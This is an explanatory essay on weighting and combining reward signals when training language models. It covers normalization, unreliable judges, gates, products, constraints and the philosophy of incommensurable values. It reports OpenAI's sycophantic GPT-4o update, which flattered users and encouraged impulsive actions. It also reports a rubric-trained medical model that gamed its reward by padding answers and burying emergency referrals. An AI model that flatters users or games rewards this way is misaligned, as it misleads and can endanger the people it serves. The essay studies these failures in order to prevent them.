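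Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods that avoid comparing values between theories, including variance normalization, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds plausible.

Scaling scores to equal variance is most attractive when there is no other basis for comparing them. There may be none for two moral theories, but a developer can ask a clinician how many padded answers are as bad as one missed referral, and giving both errors equal influence would discard that information. The method is more useful as a starting point for scores that nobody has yet compared, such as those from two reward models with unrelated scales.

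### Weights and influence in composite indices

Statisticians have studied the same gap between weights and influence in composite indices, which combine several indicators into one score for a country or university. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, measured an indicator's influence by the share of the index's variance it explains by itself. They examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the declared weights often differed greatly from the measured influence. In many cases, correlations between the indicators meant that no set of weights could have produced the influence the designers wanted.

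Suppose the medical assistant's errors occur independently and at most once per answer, with missed referrals in 2% of answers, false statements in 10%, and padding in 60%. With the clinician's weights, missed referrals produce 84% of the variance in the reward, false statements 16%, and padding less than 0.1%, even though padding accounts for 11% of the average penalty.

This need not be a fault in a reward function, because the weights set how errors trade off against each other, not each error's share of influence on the score. It would be a fault in a league table whose publisher had said that padding made up a tenth of the score. The developer can still use the variance figures to see that the model will get little information about padding from answers that also differ in more serious errors. Correlations between errors also matter. If longer answers usually contain more false statements,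 a penalty on false statements will also discourage length, even with no weight on padding.

### Lower weights for criteria that are hard to judge

An unreliable judge lowers a criterion's effective weight even if the developer leaves the nominal weight unchanged. If the judge reverses each verdict with probability e, the average score gap between answers with and without the model error shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. If e is 30%, a nominal weight of 50 has the same average effect as a weight of 20 with a perfect judge. Some methods lower the weight further because noisy verdicts can mislead training.

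In *RAR²*, a judge assesses every criterion five times for each of 16 answers. The method estimates φ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. The reliability of an average of K verdicts is then

Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

which is the share of the variation between average verdicts that comes from stable differences between the answers. With φ = 0.2, one verdict has a reliability of 0.2 and five have a reliability of 0.56. The method drops a criterion for that prompt unless there is at least a 55% probability that its reliability is 0.5 or more. Its weight becomes zero, and the remaining criteria count for more.

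On HealthBench, the filter raised a small model's score from 46.23% to 49.71%. Removing the same proportion of criteria at random reduced the score to 43.09%, so the choice of criteria mattered. A stricter threshold of 70% removed about a quarter of the criteria and gave a score of 44.62%, which is worse than using no filter.

Making a judge more consistent can also make it less accurate. When the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

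*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lowers a rule's weight gradually as its ratings become more spread out. A language model rated answers on ten safety rules, and the researchers calculated the entropy H of each rule's ratings. Entropy is low when most ratings are the same and high when they are spread evenly over the scale. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which answer people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another, so the researchers made each rule's weight proportional to exp(−H/2).

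The resulting reward model chose the better answer in 88.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, but they assume that a rule with maximum entropy rates good answers no higher than bad ones. Maximum entropy doesn't imply this. On a two-point scale, a rule that correctly gives half the answers the low rating and half the high rating has maximum entropy and is perfectly informative. Their correlations are therefore evidence about these ten rules and the model that rated them, and may not hold for other error types.

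Both methods can weight errors by how easy they are to measure rather than how important they are. A judge can recognize padding from the text alone but needs medical knowledge to recognize a missed referral. If the judge's verdicts on referrals are inconsistent, *RAR²* may drop the criterion, and the model can then leave out referrals without a penalty.

*RAR²* allows for this by protecting some criteria "for normative reasons", and it exempted criteria with large weights in its experiments. Its test also doesn't penalize an error for being rare, as long as the judge recognizes it consistently. Developers who use such a filter should protect the criteria for serious errors in the same way. If the judge is too unreliable to use for one of these errors, it is better to collect more verdicts, give the judge a checklist or bring in experts than to lower the weight, because a lower weight implies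 that the error does less harm.

### GPT-4o's flattery

Adding a reward signal can change the effective weights of the existing ones even if their nominal weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a prominent case. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

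The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably pushed the model toward sycophancy. Another cause, according to an initial explanation quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was too much focus on short-term feedback.

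OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose adding flattery to an answer lowers the primary reward by 0.3 and raises the user-feedback reward by 0.5. If both signals have a weight of 1, adding the user-feedback signal changes flattery's effect on the total reward from -0.3 to +0.2, even though the primary signal's weight and scores stay the same. Normalization can weaken the primary signal further, because a second signal increases the spread of the total. If the two signals are uncorrelated and equally variable, dividing by the new standard deviation reduces the primary signal's contribution to 71% of what it was.

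The evidence for this cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company hasn't reported an experiment that removed only the user-feedback signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. It has since said it would add a sycophancy test.

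A developer can check for this kind of shift before training by editing copies of some answers, as when measuring a reward model's exchange rate. In this case the developer adds flattery to the copies and compares the combined reward with and without the new signal. The developer should compare the advantages that reach the model as well as the raw rewards, since normalization happens between the two.

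## Alternatives to adding: vetoes, gates, products and constraints

Even when every effective weight matches the developer's intentions, a weighted sum allows *compensation*, where an answer makes up for failing one criterion by doing well on others. This is harmless when the trade is acceptable, but training tends to produce the easiest trades, including ones the developer never considered.

Under a weighted sum, making the model a given amount more likely to meet a criterion always adds the same average reward, however hard the improvement is. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for sending an emergency patient to hospital and 1 point for a reminder to drink water. A model that gets the referral right half the time needs better clinical judgment to get it right 60% of the time, which adds an average of 1 point. It can gain the same amount by adding a one-sentence reminder to every answer.

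### A rubric that made medical answers worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a reward of this kind. The training data were medical questions with rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria each. The researchers then used HealthBench to measure coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria much like those in training. *Appropriateness* is based on criteria that physicians wrote about the main decision, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, and that the researchers kept out of training.

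Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the training had worked. Answers became about four times as long. One trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that verbose text shouldn't bury the referral. In another answer, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

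Appropriateness fell with all three judges, but by different amounts. The scores above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With GPT-5.6-luna as judge, appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4, and with a model from the same family as the training judge, it fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared whole answers without a rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94%, respectively, of the medical comparisons that had a clear winner.

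The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
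| ProRubric, the researchers' method | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The reweighting tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness hardly changed, and shorter answers didn't help much either. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss.

This is good evidence that the method of combining scores matters, but the reweighting test was narrow. Tripling a weight is a small change compared with the clinician's ratio of 125 to 1. More importantly, none of the existing criteria penalized burying the main advice, so reweighting them could not penalize it directly. In a separate test, the researchers added a criterion to every rubric for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. With an ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to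 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised it from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it is so close to the physicians' own, but that is no reason for a developer to leave it out.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to 54.1. The training data can't be the cause, since a model trained only to imitate example answers from the same dataset scored 66.3.

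The researchers acknowledge that they tested only single replies, although real consultations often need follow-up questions, and that a language model did the grading. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The pattern also varied by subject. Under the weighted sum, a broader measure of appropriateness fell in science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing, which the researchers couldn't fully explain. In science, grouping the original criteria helped little, but grouping and rewriting them made a large difference.

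### Testing a reward before training

The same researchers found a cheap way to see these incentives in advance. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
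| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

An answer that drops the key advice but names one more item scores about 6 points higher under the weighted sum. Grouping the criteria removes the gain from naming an item.

However, deleting the key advice lowers each of the three rewards only slightly. One likely reason is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the group containing that advice, so deleting it made no difference to them. Grouping therefore did more to remove the incentive to add easy material than to create an incentive to keep the key advice. A developer could discover this by running the test before training.

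### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The reward is

R = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in group k and 0 otherwise, and Wₖ is the total weight of the group. The language model also rewrites each group as one description with a *failure clause*, such as "delays urgent care," that makes the whole group fail.

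If the criteria are independent, improving one of them is worth the group's full weight multiplied by the probability that all the others hold. With three others, each met half the time, that is an eighth of the group's weight. If the other three always hold, it is the full weight. The model therefore gains most by completing a group that is nearly complete.

Group scores are still added together, so a good score on one group can offset a failure on another. Answer lengths reflect this, averaging 9,800 characters with ProRubric, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 with the weighted sum.

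Putting all the criteria in one group would stop success on one criterion from compensating for failure on another, but it would also remove much of the signal. Suppose an answer meets each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time. It then meets all 20 12% of the time, and 35% of groups of eight answers contain no success, so GRPO learns nothing from them. If it meets each criterion 80% of the time, 91% of groups contain no success. In the version of ProRubric with a single group of criteria, all the answers received the same reward in 63% to 66% of the sampled groups of answers. Appropriateness was the same as with several groups of criteria, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

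Strict grouping also magnifies judging mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer passes a 20-item group only 36% of the time.

### Gates on essential criteria

A *gate* is a less demanding rule that applies only to the criteria the developer considers essential. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, multiply an ordinary weighted sum by a gate m:

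R = m × Σ wₖsₖ

The gate is 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. Otherwise it is 1. An answer can therefore earn points for extra detail only after it has met the essentials.

They trained a model that answers questions about images. On one of their three training datasets, the model averaged 78.1 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 when the reward checked only the final answer. The method also changed how the criteria were written, checked and rescaled, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

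*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of a failure further. It scores AI agents on the safety of their tool use, the inputs they give to tools, the safety of their replies, and their helpfulness. An agent that breaks a non-negotiable rule gets a penalty score only on the dimension that rule belongs to, and the dimension scores then go into a weighted sum. Depending on the weights, a high helpfulness score can still make up for the violation.

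A gate can also connect one criterion to another. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, object that a weighted sum can give an answer credit for using evidence even when its facts are wrong. For each rubric, they have a graph of which criteria depend on which others. If pᵢ is the judge's probability that criterion i holds, their method, GEAR, replaces it with

qᵢ = pᵢ × Π [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

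where the product runs over the criteria j on which i depends. The factor λⱼᵢ is the share of credit that remains if criterion j fails. They set it to 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the second criterion is irrelevant unless the first holds. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that an answer uses evidence well but only 30% sure that its facts are right. With a strong dependency, the credit for evidence falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40.

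They compared this with a weighted sum and with a strict gate, which gave a criterion no credit if another criterion it depended on failed. With Qwen2.5-7B, the HealthBench scores were 62.9 for GEAR, 56.7 for the sum and 54.6 for the strict gate. The strict gate did worse than the sum on all three benchmarks with both models they tried.

That seems to conflict with the gains from strict grouping in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The two studies used different models, rubrics and rules, so the strictness of the rule can't be the only explanation. Judge noise may contribute, because one wrong verdict can cancel credit that an answer deserved. The benchmark also matters, because Lv and colleagues measured the kind of HealthBench score that rose in the other study while appropriateness fell. Their results support soft gates over strict ones for raising rubric scores, but don't show which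 rule does better on the decision that matters most to a patient.

### Rewards that depend on another reward

A developer can make an easy reward available only when the model succeeds at a harder task. Liu and colleagues did this with the length reward for mathematics problems:

length reward = 1 if the answer is correct and within the limit, and 0 otherwise

If correctness and brevity are each worth 1 point, an ordinary sum gives 1 point to both a short wrong answer and a long correct one. The conditioned reward counts brevity only when the answer is correct, so the short wrong answer gets 0 and the long correct one still gets 1. A short correct answer gets 2 under both methods.

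With the paper's own training algorithm, the change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model was 55.4% accurate but usually exceeded the limit, so training with the change still kept most of the reduction in length. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the developer weighs four or five more correct answers per hundred against twelve more that are too long.

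Conditioning suits this task because brevity has little value in a wrong solution. It would be a poor rule for the medical assistant if the harder criterion were a complete diagnosis. Clear emergency advice still helps a patient without a diagnosis, and the assistant should get credit for giving it.

### Products

OpenAI used multiplication for safety training in GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward of

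r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0, so no amount of helpfulness can earn it a reward. A reply that declines a dangerous request can still have a high h if it explains why and offers useful alternatives. A bare refusal scores poorly even if it is perfectly safe.

Multiplying quality scores avoids the problem that zeros cause when developers multiply error counts, because a quality score of zero is the worst result. But a high score can still make up for a low one unless the low one is zero. A reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets 0.45, more than a perfectly safe reply with h = 0.4. The logarithm of the product is log h + log s, so a 1% rise in helpfulness offsets about a 1% fall in safety. A developer who thinks a borderline violation should count for more could use h × s², which reduces the first reply's reward to 0.225.

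In a controlled experiment, reviewers rated two models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They judged 90% of replies safe from the model with the new training and 87% from the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The new training also included different example answers for the model to imitate, so these differences can't all be attributed to the product. Automatic grading found a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though overall the remaining violations tended to be less severe.

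### Rewards with diminishing returns

Developers can also keep the sum but make each further improvement worth less once a score is good enough. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow the idea from economics, where an extra piece of bread is worth more to a hungry person. In the version that worked best for them, a score r becomes

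- ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above the threshold τ
- β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ

They set τ to 0 and β to 2, and transformed the harmlessness score but not the helpfulness score. Suppose answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 1 and 0.8. A plain sum ranks A first, 2 to 1.8. After the transformation, A's total is 4 − 4 = 0 and B's is 1 + ln 1.8, or about 1.59, so B ranks first.

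The exchange rate now depends on how harmful the answer already is. One point of harmlessness is worth 2 points of helpfulness below the threshold, 1 point just above it and a fifth of a point when harmlessness is 4. The threshold has to correspond to a real level of harm. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score would not change the ranking under a plain sum, but it would put many harmful answers above the threshold.

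In tests on Gemma 2B, a small model, a judge preferred the transformed version's answers for harmlessness in 75% of comparisons that weren't ties, and for helpfulness in 52%. The baseline gave both scores a weight of 1, so some of the gain may come from the heavier penalty on harm, which a developer could also get by raising the harmlessness weight.

### Limits on an error rate

A developer can limit how often an error occurs instead of assigning it a weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach to language models. They asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model R on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model C on the harmlessness judgments. A positive cost means the answer is harmful.

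They first wrote the goal as the highest average reward with C ≤ 0 for every answer. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

The number d makes the limit stricter or looser. The training algorithm then maximizes

E[R] − λ(E[C] + d)

and adjusts λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, along the way. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. If it is below the limit, λ falls.

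Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Between rounds, they also collected new prompts that provoked harmful answers, so the limit wasn't the only cause of the drop. In a separate comparison, they tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

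The multiplier is itself a weight. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, subtracts the multiplier times the cost from the reward before each PPO update in its language model experiment. A developer who sets a limit therefore still gets an exchange rate between errors, and can read it from the multiplier at the end of training. Suppose the developer limits missed referrals to 1 in 100 answers and keeps the clinician's weights of 10 for a false statement and 0.4 for padding. If the multiplier settles at 30 points per missed referral, one missed referral counts as much as 75 padded answers. The clinician would have accepted up to 125 padded answers to avoid one missed referral, so the limit should be tighter.

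A limit is useful when a hospital or regulator has already set a maximum error rate. But once the model's error rate is well below that maximum, the multiplier can fall to zero, and training then stops rewarding further reductions, whereas an ordinary weight would keep rewarding them.

With a limit on an average, safe answers can again compensate for unsafe ones. Under Dai and colleagues' cost model, nine very safe answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one terrible answer with a cost of 9. Scoring each answer 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise stops safe answers from earning this credit, but it treats all violations alike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026),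 later methods require the limit to hold with high probability or constrain the whole distribution of costs.

### Compromises that fixed weights can't reach

Some good compromises never have the highest weighted sum. Suppose a developer has three versions of an assistant, scored from 0 to 1:

| Version | Thoroughness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0 | 1 |

None of them is better than another on both scores, so all three are on the *Pareto front*, the set of options that can't be improved on one score without a loss on another. Let the weights be w and 1 − w. The weighted total is w for version X, 1 − w for Z and 0.4 for Y. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so Y never has the highest total.

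On a graph of the two scores, all options with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The option with the best total is the last one the line touches as it slides outward. If the front bulges outward, lines with different slopes touch different parts of it last. Y lies in a dent between X and Z, so no line touches it last, whatever the slope. If Y scored 0.6 on both, it would lie on a bulge and equal weights would choose it.

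Multiplying the two scores selects Y, because its product is 0.16 and the products for X and Z are 0. Choosing the option with the highest lower score also selects Y, which has a lower score of 0.4, compared with 0 for X and Z. So does maximizing thoroughness while requiring brevity to be at least 0.4. But enforcing that requirement with a Lagrange multiplier can't find Y, because at any given moment the algorithm maximizes a weighted sum. That sum is highest for X when the multiplier is below 1 and for Z when it is above 1, so training may swing between them.

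This problem is less serious if only averages matter. A model that answers like X half the time and like Z the other half averages 0.5 on both scores, which is better than Y. Since language models choose their words partly at random, they could in principle learn such a mixture. But each user would get an answer that is either thorough and long-winded or brief and superficial. If a somewhat thorough, somewhat brief answer is better for each user, the developer needs a nonlinear reward for individual answers.

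### Vetoes and strict priorities

MCDA has used vetoes for decades. In ELECTRE, a family of methods that Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, one option *outranks* another if it is at least as good on criteria with enough total weight and not too much worse on any single criterion.

Suppose missed referrals have a weight of 0.4, false statements 0.35 and padding 0.25, and an answer can outrank another only if it is better on criteria with a total weight of at least 0.6. Answer A misses a referral but has no other errors. Answer B gives the referral but contains a false statement and some padding. A is better on false statements and padding, which total 0.6, but its missed referral triggers the veto. B is better only on the referral, and 0.4 is too low, so neither answer outranks the other.

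The weights here work like votes rather than exchange rates, so the size of an advantage matters only if it triggers the veto. Leaving A and B unranked may be appropriate, but GRPO requires a number for each. A developer could score each answer by how many others in the group it outranks, though the score would then depend on which other answers the model happened to produce.

A *lexicographic order* ranks every pair but gives each criterion strict priority over the next. It compares answers on missed referrals first, then on false statements if they tie, and then on padding if they tie again. When error counts are limited, a weighted sum can reproduce this order. If no answer has more than 20 padded passages, a weight of 21 on each false statement and 1 on each padded passage always puts accuracy first.

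The sum no longer works as a strict priority when training deals with probabilities. Under a true lexicographic rule, the developer would pad every answer to lower the chance of a missed referral by any amount, even one in a billion. No finite weight has that effect. Any assistant that answers medical questions has some chance of missing an emergency, so a model that followed the rule would probably send everyone with a symptom to hospital.

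A gate that sets the reward to zero for a missed referral is much weaker in practice than a strict priority. Within one answer, no amount of concise and accurate text can make up for the missed referral. But training maximizes the average reward over many answers, so improvements to other answers can make up for it. Suppose a good answer gets 1, a padded one 0.9, and one that misses a referral 0. Turning ten padded answers into good ones gains 1 point, enough to offset one more missed referral, whereas the clinician's figure was 125.

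The developer can correct this by lowering the reward for answers that fail the gate. Padding lowers the reward by 0.1 here, so a missed referral should lower it by 12.5, which means a reward of −11.5 instead of 0. Every answer without the referral then gets −11.5, however good the rest of it is, and the exchange rate between answers is 125 again, unless normalization cancels it.

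## Incommensurable errors

All the exchange rates so far came from someone willing to name one. A clinician may instead say that an omission and a padded passage can't be compared. The developer should ask what the clinician means before making up a figure, because people use "can't be compared" for three different claims.

### No unit, no ranking or no trade

The clinician may mean that the two errors have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces this idea to Greek mathematics. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is longer. Similarly, a clinician can be sure that a missed referral is worse than a padded answer without knowing how many times worse. The entry recommends reserving the word *incommensurable* for the lack of a common unit.

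A stronger claim is that two answers can be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

The clinician may also mean that trading one error for the other is wrong. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz explains the indignation by saying that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what makes a person capable of it, rather than by saying that companionship is worth more than money. A doctor might similarly refuse to let an assistant lie to patients to get them to hospital sooner, while admitting that the patients would be healthier for it. This doctor can rank the outcomes but still objects to the trade. A flat rule against deception would express that objection better than a large weight on false statements.

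The encyclopedia describes an experiment by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas in which people chose between money and things that lose value when traded, such as friendship. People tended to choose friendship, and they found these choices easier than the others. The researchers concluded that people were following a rule rather than calculating a trade-off.

*Completeness* requires that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Only the claim that some answers are incomparable denies this. A strict priority for missed referrals over padding is complete, although it sets no finite exchange rate between the two errors.

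### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a patient with newly diagnosed diabetes asks how to manage it. Answer A leaves out one useful piece of advice and has nine padded passages. Answer B leaves out three pieces of advice but has only one padded passage. Answer A+ is the same as A with one padded passage removed. A nurse compares them and makes three judgments:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
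2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

The first judgment leaves open that A and B are equally good. But if they were, then A+, which is better than A, would also be better than B, and the nurse denies that. So A and B aren't equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

Raz made the argument famous with a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where slightly improving the legal career still doesn't make it seem better than the musical one. R. Duncan Luce had published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

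No single reward can reproduce the nurse's judgments that neither A nor B is better, that A+ is better than A, and that A+ is still not better than B. If A and B get different rewards, one of them ranks higher. If they get the same reward, A+ has to get more than A and therefore more than B, even if it only corrects one comma.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Raz accepts the conclusion and says that such options are incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that none of the three relations holds but denies that this makes the options incomparable. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang, 1997), she argues that valuable things can always be compared, and in more ways than people usually suppose. In later work, she defends a fourth relation, *parity*. Two options on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equal.

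Chang argues for parity in small steps. If enough padded passages are added to answer A, say 40, it becomes clearly worse than B and is therefore comparable with it. Chang assumes that when two items are very different, a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Removing the extra passages one at a time then leads back to A, so A must also be comparable with B. Several philosophers have questioned this argument. It has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough of them does.

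John Broome thinks that these cases are vague. As A loses padding, there is a range in which it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. His argument depends on the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Suppose there were a range in which it was false that either answer was better. At its edge, it would be false that B was better but unclear whether A was. By the principle, A would then be better, so the edge would be sharp. But "better" doesn't have sharp edges, so there can be no such range.

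*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) gives a counterexample to the principle. Workers are soldering a crown onto a bronze statue, and it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze isn't heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. The same reasoning implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Both can be true only if part of the crown belongs to the statue and part doesn't, which is absurd.

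Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness reading without the principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. Vagueness and incomparability may also coexist, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) offers a model that allows both.

### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues reject Broome's argument but go further than he does in defending completeness. They argue that every comparative expression in ordinary language satisfies it, including "better than". If one answer isn't as good as another, people conclude that the other is better, and this inference would be invalid if the two could be incomparable.

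Their stronger argument starts from the principle that a good thing is better than a thing that isn't good. If a hopeless answer is improved in tiny steps until it is good, some step turns an answer X that isn't good into a good answer X+. If small-improvement cases are as common as their defenders suggest, there should be an answer Y that is incomparable with both. But if Y is good, it is better than X, and if Y isn't good, X+ is better than Y, so Y is comparable with one of them either way.

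A defender of incomparability could reply that no answer is incomparable with answers on both sides of the line between good and not good. Dorr and colleagues object that trade-offs look just as hard near that line as anywhere else, and that "very good" and "extremely good" would each need a similar line. Risberg and Carlsson (*In defense of value incomparability*, 2024) reply to the arguments based on this principle and maintain that incomparability is possible.

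Dorr and colleagues also explain why the small-improvement argument seems convincing. When people say that neither answer is better, they may mean that neither is *definitely* better, much as they might say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald. People also use "equally good" loosely. A hiring committee can call two CVs equally good without implying that one more term of teaching would have put either candidate ahead.

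This is a strong argument about the meaning of "better", but a developer can't use it to choose weights. Dorr and colleagues think there is a correct way to weigh omissions against padding, but they compare this to the idea that a single cent can separate a good career from one that isn't good. Nobody can find such an exact cutoff by asking a nurse. On any of these views, the nurse's firm judgments may fit a range of exchange rates, leaving the developer to choose one within it.

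### What a single reward assumes

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that a single reward function assumes completeness, meaning that any two options can be compared, so an AI system that maximizes one can't recognize when options are incomparable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism and gives the example of a person choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

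Keeping the scores separate and finding the Pareto front doesn't solve the problem, because the front doesn't show how the options on it compare with each other. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither has more of both fruits, so both are on the front, whether a shopper likes the two bundles equally or can't rank them. Two options can also be on the front when one is obviously better. For example, an answer that misses an emergency referral but has no padding is on the same front as one that gives the referral and has a single padded passage.

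Choices between answers don't directly reveal incomparability. Someone who chooses A over B may prefer A, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and formed a preference only after more thought. Wang argues that a model trained on the choices can't distinguish these cases.

Suppose annotators comparing the diabetes answers choose A+ over A 95% of the time, but split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, using the log-odds formula for inferring weights, predicts that A+ beats A 79% of the time, A+ beats B 66% of the time and B beats A 66% of the time. It therefore ranks B between A+ and A, although no majority of annotators preferred A+ to B or B to A.

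A developer can use the same data to check whether A and B are equally good. If they were, A+ should beat B about as often as it beats A. If annotators split evenly between A and B, and also between A+ and B, this suggests that A and B aren't equally good, though they needn't be incomparable. Half the annotators may strongly prefer complete answers and the other half short ones, or they may all be unsure what the missing advice is worth. The developer can rule out the first explanation by giving all three comparisons to the same person several times, but ruling out the second requires asking for reasons. Wang doubts that offering annotators an "incommensurable" option would work on a large scale, because few people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty, and a small group of trained experts wouldn't be representative.

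### Whether there has to be a right weight

Spizzirri (2026) raises a broader objection in *The Specification Trap*, arguing, after the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, more information would not help developers find the right weights, because there is "no right weighting to know". For example, a system that moderates online content has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, and Spizzirri regards any fixed weights on them as arbitrary.

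Some weightings are clearly wrong, even if none is uniquely right. Anyone would agree that it is a mistake to count a missed referral the same as one padded answer. Wang allows that experts could agree on all the relevant values and still find several weightings permissible. The developer can then choose one of these without claiming that the others are mistaken.

The developer also has to decide which model to release, if any. Spizzirri points out that methods that keep the goals separate only postpone the problem, because a system that acts needs an implicit weighting, an arbitrary way to break ties or a human decision each time. This criticism is fair, but it also weakens the objection to explicit weights. If the trade-off has to be settled somehow under every method, it is better to settle it where other people can see and challenge the choice.

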